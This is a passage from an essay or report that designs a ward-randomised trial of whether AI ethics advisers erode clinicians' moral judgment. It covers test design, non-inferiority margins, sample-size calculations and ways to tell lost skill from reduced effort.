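
The best measure for a trial would be a purpose-built written test, plus a couple of stations for skills that can't be assessed in writing. Each sitting could have 12 short cases.

Four of the cases would look like routine work. For example, the doctor has to write the next day's plan for a woman with dementia who is hardly eating, and a nurse's note mentions that the younger daughter rang in tears. Nobody mentions an ethical problem. Only two of the four cases would contain an ethical problem, and the score would be the number of problems noticed minus the number of false alarms. These cases must come first, before anything else reveals that the test is about ethics.

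Four would be consensus cases, so researchers could mark the answers right or wrong. A panel of ethics professors could set the correct answers, as one did for Sokol's honesty test. The panel members should answer separately, and the researchers should drop any case on which they disagree. Familiar scenarios are too easy to show which clinicians are better, though. Most of those on Sokol's remedial ethics course score between 39 and 42 out of 44. Altered cases, such as the one in which the parents have already consented to a transfusion, should distinguish people who read the details from people who recognise a type of case.

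The last four cases would be contested, and raters would score only the reasoning. They could ask whether the clinician sought the facts that matter, described fairly what each person wants, answered the best objection to her own choice and said what would change her mind. Two raters should mark each answer without knowing who wrote it, when, or which group the writer was in. They will see which option she chose, so the researchers should check that answers for and against a feeding tube score equally well.

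Clinicians who have read a chatbot's advice for six months may also start to write like it. They may list all four principles and every possible stakeholder, which a rubric that counts considerations would reward. Raters should therefore credit a consideration only when the clinician connects it to the facts of the case and explains how much weight it deserves. Using a language model to grade the answers would be risky, since it might give higher scores to prose like its own.

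### The trial, step by step

The trial would compare hospital wards with no AI ethics adviser, wards with an adviser that gives a verdict and reasons, and wards with an adviser that asks questions before giving any view. Both advisers should run on the same model with different instructions, so that they differ only in design.

1. Every clinician takes the test without AI. Nobody learns which group their ward is in until they have finished.
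2. The researchers randomly assign whole wards. If they assigned individuals, a doctor with an adviser would soon be passing its advice to a colleague without one.
3. For six months, clinicians in two of the groups take their ethical dilemmas to their adviser. The software logs each consultation.
4. Everyone takes a new version of the test with AI off, under supervision and without phones. They may look up the law and hospital policy, as they could on the ward.
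5. The next day, clinicians handle four consensus cases with actors. Those with an adviser may use it, and one of its four pieces of advice is deliberately wrong.
6. The advisers stay off for two months, and then everyone takes a third version of the test.

The initial test is essential because without it researchers couldn't tell what six months of advice changed. The experiment with military cadets had no such test, which is one reason it provides no evidence about skill. The researchers should rotate the three versions of the test so that a third of each group starts with each version. Otherwise, a harder second version would look like a decline in skill.

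Giving clinicians wrong advice is safe only in simulations with actors, and only if the researchers tell the clinicians afterwards which advice was wrong and why. Clinicians should also agree beforehand that some of the advice may be faulty. Knowing this will make them more alert than usual, so the session will probably underestimate how often they would follow bad advice on the ward. The AI adviser that asks questions would ask a misleading one, such as how the doctor plans to tell the parents that she is overriding their refusal, when they have actually consented. The group without AI sees the same actors, which shows how often clinicians make these mistakes anyway. A clinician who follows wrong advice but handles similar cases correctly with the AI off has shown automation bias, while one who gets both wrong may lack the skill.

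The group without an adviser is the hardest to maintain. Most physicians already use chatbots, and some will ask one about an ethical case even if the trial's rules forbid it. The researchers can't prevent this, but they can survey participants about it anonymously. In most trials, participants who don't keep to their assigned group make a treatment look less effective than it is, which is a cautious error. Here they would make the groups more alike, so the adviser would look harmless. The team should therefore analyse the results twice, once with everyone and once with only the clinicians who kept to their group.

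### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If the trial finds no statistically significant difference between the wards with a verdict adviser and those without one, the adviser might do no harm, or the trial might have been too small to detect the harm.

In *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*, Qi (2026) does not treat a nonsignificant difference between two groups of students as proof that the groups were equal. Before any teaching, the groups differed by only 0.03 points on a five-point test, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences compatible with the data) ran from –0.18 to 0.24. The standard deviation was 0.49, so one group could have been ahead by nearly half a standard deviation.

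A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that clinicians have lost an unacceptable amount of skill, and tests whether the data rule that out. Before it starts, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They conclude that skill is preserved only if the whole confidence interval for the loss falls below that margin.

A reasonable limit on the acceptable loss of moral judgment might be 0.3 standard deviations, or about 4.5 points on the Moral Competence Test. If the adviser caused a loss of that size, a clinician in the middle of the group that used it would rank about 38th from the bottom among 100 colleagues who had no adviser. The limit depends on how much skill a hospital would give up for easier access to advice, which can't be worked out statistically, so clinicians, ethicists and patients should help to set it.

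With the sample size worked out below, the confidence interval would extend about 0.2 standard deviations either side of the result. Possible results for the wards with a verdict adviser, compared with wards without AI, include:

| Result | Confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 behind | 0.25 behind to 0.15 ahead | Skill preserved, within the margin |
| 0.15 behind | 0.35 behind to 0.05 ahead | Unclear, though the difference is "not significant" |
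| 0.55 behind | 0.75 behind to 0.35 behind | A loss larger than the margin |

With this method, random error in the test makes a real loss look smaller, because it inflates the standard deviation against which researchers measure the loss. On a test with the Ontario stations' reliability of 0.28, a true loss of 0.3 standard deviations would appear as only about 0.16, and the adviser could easily pass. On a test with a reliability of 0.84, the same loss would appear as about 0.27. The written test should therefore provide the main result, and the stations should only supplement it.

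### How many clinicians the trial needs

For one comparison, such as a verdict adviser against no AI, the starting formula is

clinicians per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = about 175

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing that skill is preserved if the adviser makes no difference. The 2 accounts for random error in both groups' averages, and the 0.3 is the margin. Because the margin is squared, halving it would quadruple the number of clinicians needed.

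The initial test reduces the number. If clinicians' initial scores correlate at 0.6 with their later ones, they account for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in the later scores. The researchers can remove that part, which leaves 64%:

175 × (1 – 0.6²) = 112

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for a written test. The spread of the scores and gains that Qi reports implies a correlation of about 0.65 over a few weeks, although those students saw the same scenarios twice. A correlation of 0.6 is not plausible for a handful of stations, because their scores are mostly random error and can't predict later scores well.

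Assigning whole wards raises the number again. Clinicians on the same ward share a senior doctor and habits, so ten of them provide less information than ten people from ten different wards. If 5% of the variation in scores lies between wards (an intracluster correlation of 0.05), then with ten clinicians on each ward

112 × (1 + (10 – 1) × 0.05) = 112 × 1.45 = about 163

The study would need 17 wards in each of three groups, or 51 wards and 510 clinicians in all. If one clinician in five drops out, the researchers would have to recruit 13 per ward to finish with ten.

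The 5% is a guess and may be low. Among Qi's university classes, the figure was 10.6% for the initial scores and 6.7% for the gains. The trial would need 18 wards per group at 6.7% and 22 at 10.6%. The calculation also assumes that the adviser does no harm. If the true loss were 0.1 standard deviations, well within the margin, the trial would have slightly less than an even chance of showing that skill is preserved.

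### What the ethics teaching study did

Qi's study is a useful model because it randomised groups, scored open answers and tested people again later. In spring 2026, 16 classes at three universities in Zhengzhou, China, took part. Half had four weekly sessions on the ethics of using AI in academic work, including a discussion of dilemmas, and the others had their ordinary lessons. The 240 students who finished the study wrote answers to six scenarios, such as an essay that a student had secretly drafted with AI. For each scenario they said what was ethically relevant, what ought to happen and what they would do. Two raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which group the student was in or when the answer was written.

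The average rose by 0.35 points among the students who were taught and did not change among the others. Four weeks later, the taught students had kept 59.9% of their gain (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 69.8%). The trial with clinicians could use a similar ratio to measure how much of any loss remains after the break.

The result also shows that a test of this kind can detect a change in skill, which researchers have yet to show for the sensitivity questionnaires. Qi used the same scenarios all three times, so the students' familiarity with them may have helped, but it can't explain the whole gain because the students in the ordinary lessons saw the scenarios just as often. The scenarios concerned coursework, though, and didn't involve patients or their families. The taught classes may also have tried harder because they knew they had received something new.

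### Lost skill or less effort

Clinicians who do worse with AI off may have lost skill, or they may be trying less hard because they are used to help. A difference in effort could easily produce a gap larger than the margin. Zielina and colleagues found that medical students who took 15 minutes over the Moral Competence Test scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than those who took five. This doesn't prove that taking longer raises the score, because the slower students may have been more careful people, and psychology students showed no such link. Still, a trial that ignored effort could mistake impatience developed over six months for a loss of moral judgment.

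The researchers could vary effort by telling a random half of the clinicians on each ward, at the six-month test, that an ethicist will read their answers and discuss them in person. If the verdict group does worse only among clinicians who weren't told this, the cause is probably lack of effort. Lost skill is more likely if the gap is the same in both halves. The comparison would be rough, because detecting a difference in the gap between the halves takes far more people than detecting the gap itself.

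After a clinician has finished a case, testers could also ask whether there is anyone else she would want to hear from. Suppose clinicians from the verdict wards name the younger daughter as soon as they are asked, but seldom mention her unprompted. They still know that relatives matter but have stopped asking themselves whom else to hear from, so they have become worse at noticing even if their reasoning is intact.

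If the gap closes during the two-month break without any retraining, the cause was probably reduced effort or attention, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists. But clinicians also handle dilemmas unaided during the break, so they may instead be relearning a skill they had lost. Recovery within the first week would point to reduced effort, so the researchers could test a few wards early.

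### When the model changes

A newer model will probably replace the original before a trial with six months of use ends. The simplest solution is to keep the same version throughout, if the developer allows it. But that version might become noticeably worse than the chatbot on clinicians' phones, which would tempt them to switch.

If an update is unavoidable, the team should change both advisers on the same day and record the date. Before the change, it should put a fixed set of consensus and contested cases to the old and new versions several times and compare the verdicts, the reasons and the weight each version gives to autonomy. The team should specify in advance, in the trial's plan, how large a difference would make the new version a different treatment. If the difference is larger than that, the researchers should report results before and after the change separately, though each will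 be less certain; otherwise the trial can carry on.

Starting wards in waves a month or two apart would help researchers partly separate the effect of an update to the adviser from the effect of long use, because the update would reach some wards in their first month and others in their fifth. But if the adviser starts giving dangerous advice about real patients, the team should correct it immediately, even if that disrupts the trial.

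### A cheaper first study

Marking alone would make the full trial expensive. On each of three occasions, 510 clinicians would each write eight answers, and two raters would read every answer. At three minutes per reading, the marking would take more than 1,200 hours.

A first study could recruit 120 junior doctors and run entirely online. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to an AI adviser that gives verdicts and half to no AI. Everyone would work through two invented dilemmas a week for six weeks, a total of 12, which is as many as some clinicians meet in a year. They would take the test without AI at the start, at the end and, as in Qi's study, four weeks later.

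With 60 doctors per group, the study could reliably detect only a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it would be unlikely to show that skill is preserved. Invented cases may also teach less, and matter less to doctors, than real ones. The study's main purpose would be to find out whether the test works. If it does, experienced clinical ethicists should score well above first-year students, and a short course should raise scores. If neither happens, the large trial would be a waste of money, because it would find no loss whatever effect the adviser had. The study would also show how closely initial and later scores correlate, which the sample-size calculation has to assume.

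Hospitals that already use an AI adviser could collect some evidence themselves. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling*, guidance for the British health service, suggests that staff handle some cases without the AI, to keep their skills and to compare the AI with people. An ethicist could score the reasoning in those cases every few months. The hospital would have to choose the cases at random, because staff would probably choose the easy ones.

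### Which results would count for and against deskilling

The strongest evidence for moral deskilling would be clinicians on the verdict wards falling behind those without AI by more than the margin, doing no better when they expected an ethicist to read their answers, and still lagging after the two-month break. The case would be stronger still if clinicians on the wards where the adviser asked questions first did keep pace with those without AI, since that would suggest the cause was lost practice in weighing cases rather than the presence of AI.

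The trial would provide evidence against erosion if the confidence interval fell within the margin both at six months and after the break, on a test already shown to detect change. The separate scores for noticing, consensus cases and contested cases would also have to hold steady, because clinicians could offset a decline in noticing by writing better justifications. If the logs recorded that the typical clinician consulted the adviser only twice, the trial would have shown only that two consultations do no harm.

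Some results would support neither side. If all three groups declined equally, the cause would be something else, perhaps staffing or tiredness with the test. If the verdict group did worse only when its adviser was wrong, clinicians would need protection from automation bias but would not have lost their skill.

Trainees are expected to improve, so a steady score does not show that their moral judgment is developing normally. If a junior doctor who used an AI that gives verdicts scored the same after six months, while trainees without AI improved, that would be a sign of never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill.

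Researchers should also count the ethics consultations and family meetings on each ward, in case Hovd is right that institutions lose more than individual clinicians do. Otherwise they could report that moral judgment was preserved on wards where families like the two daughters did not get a meeting.
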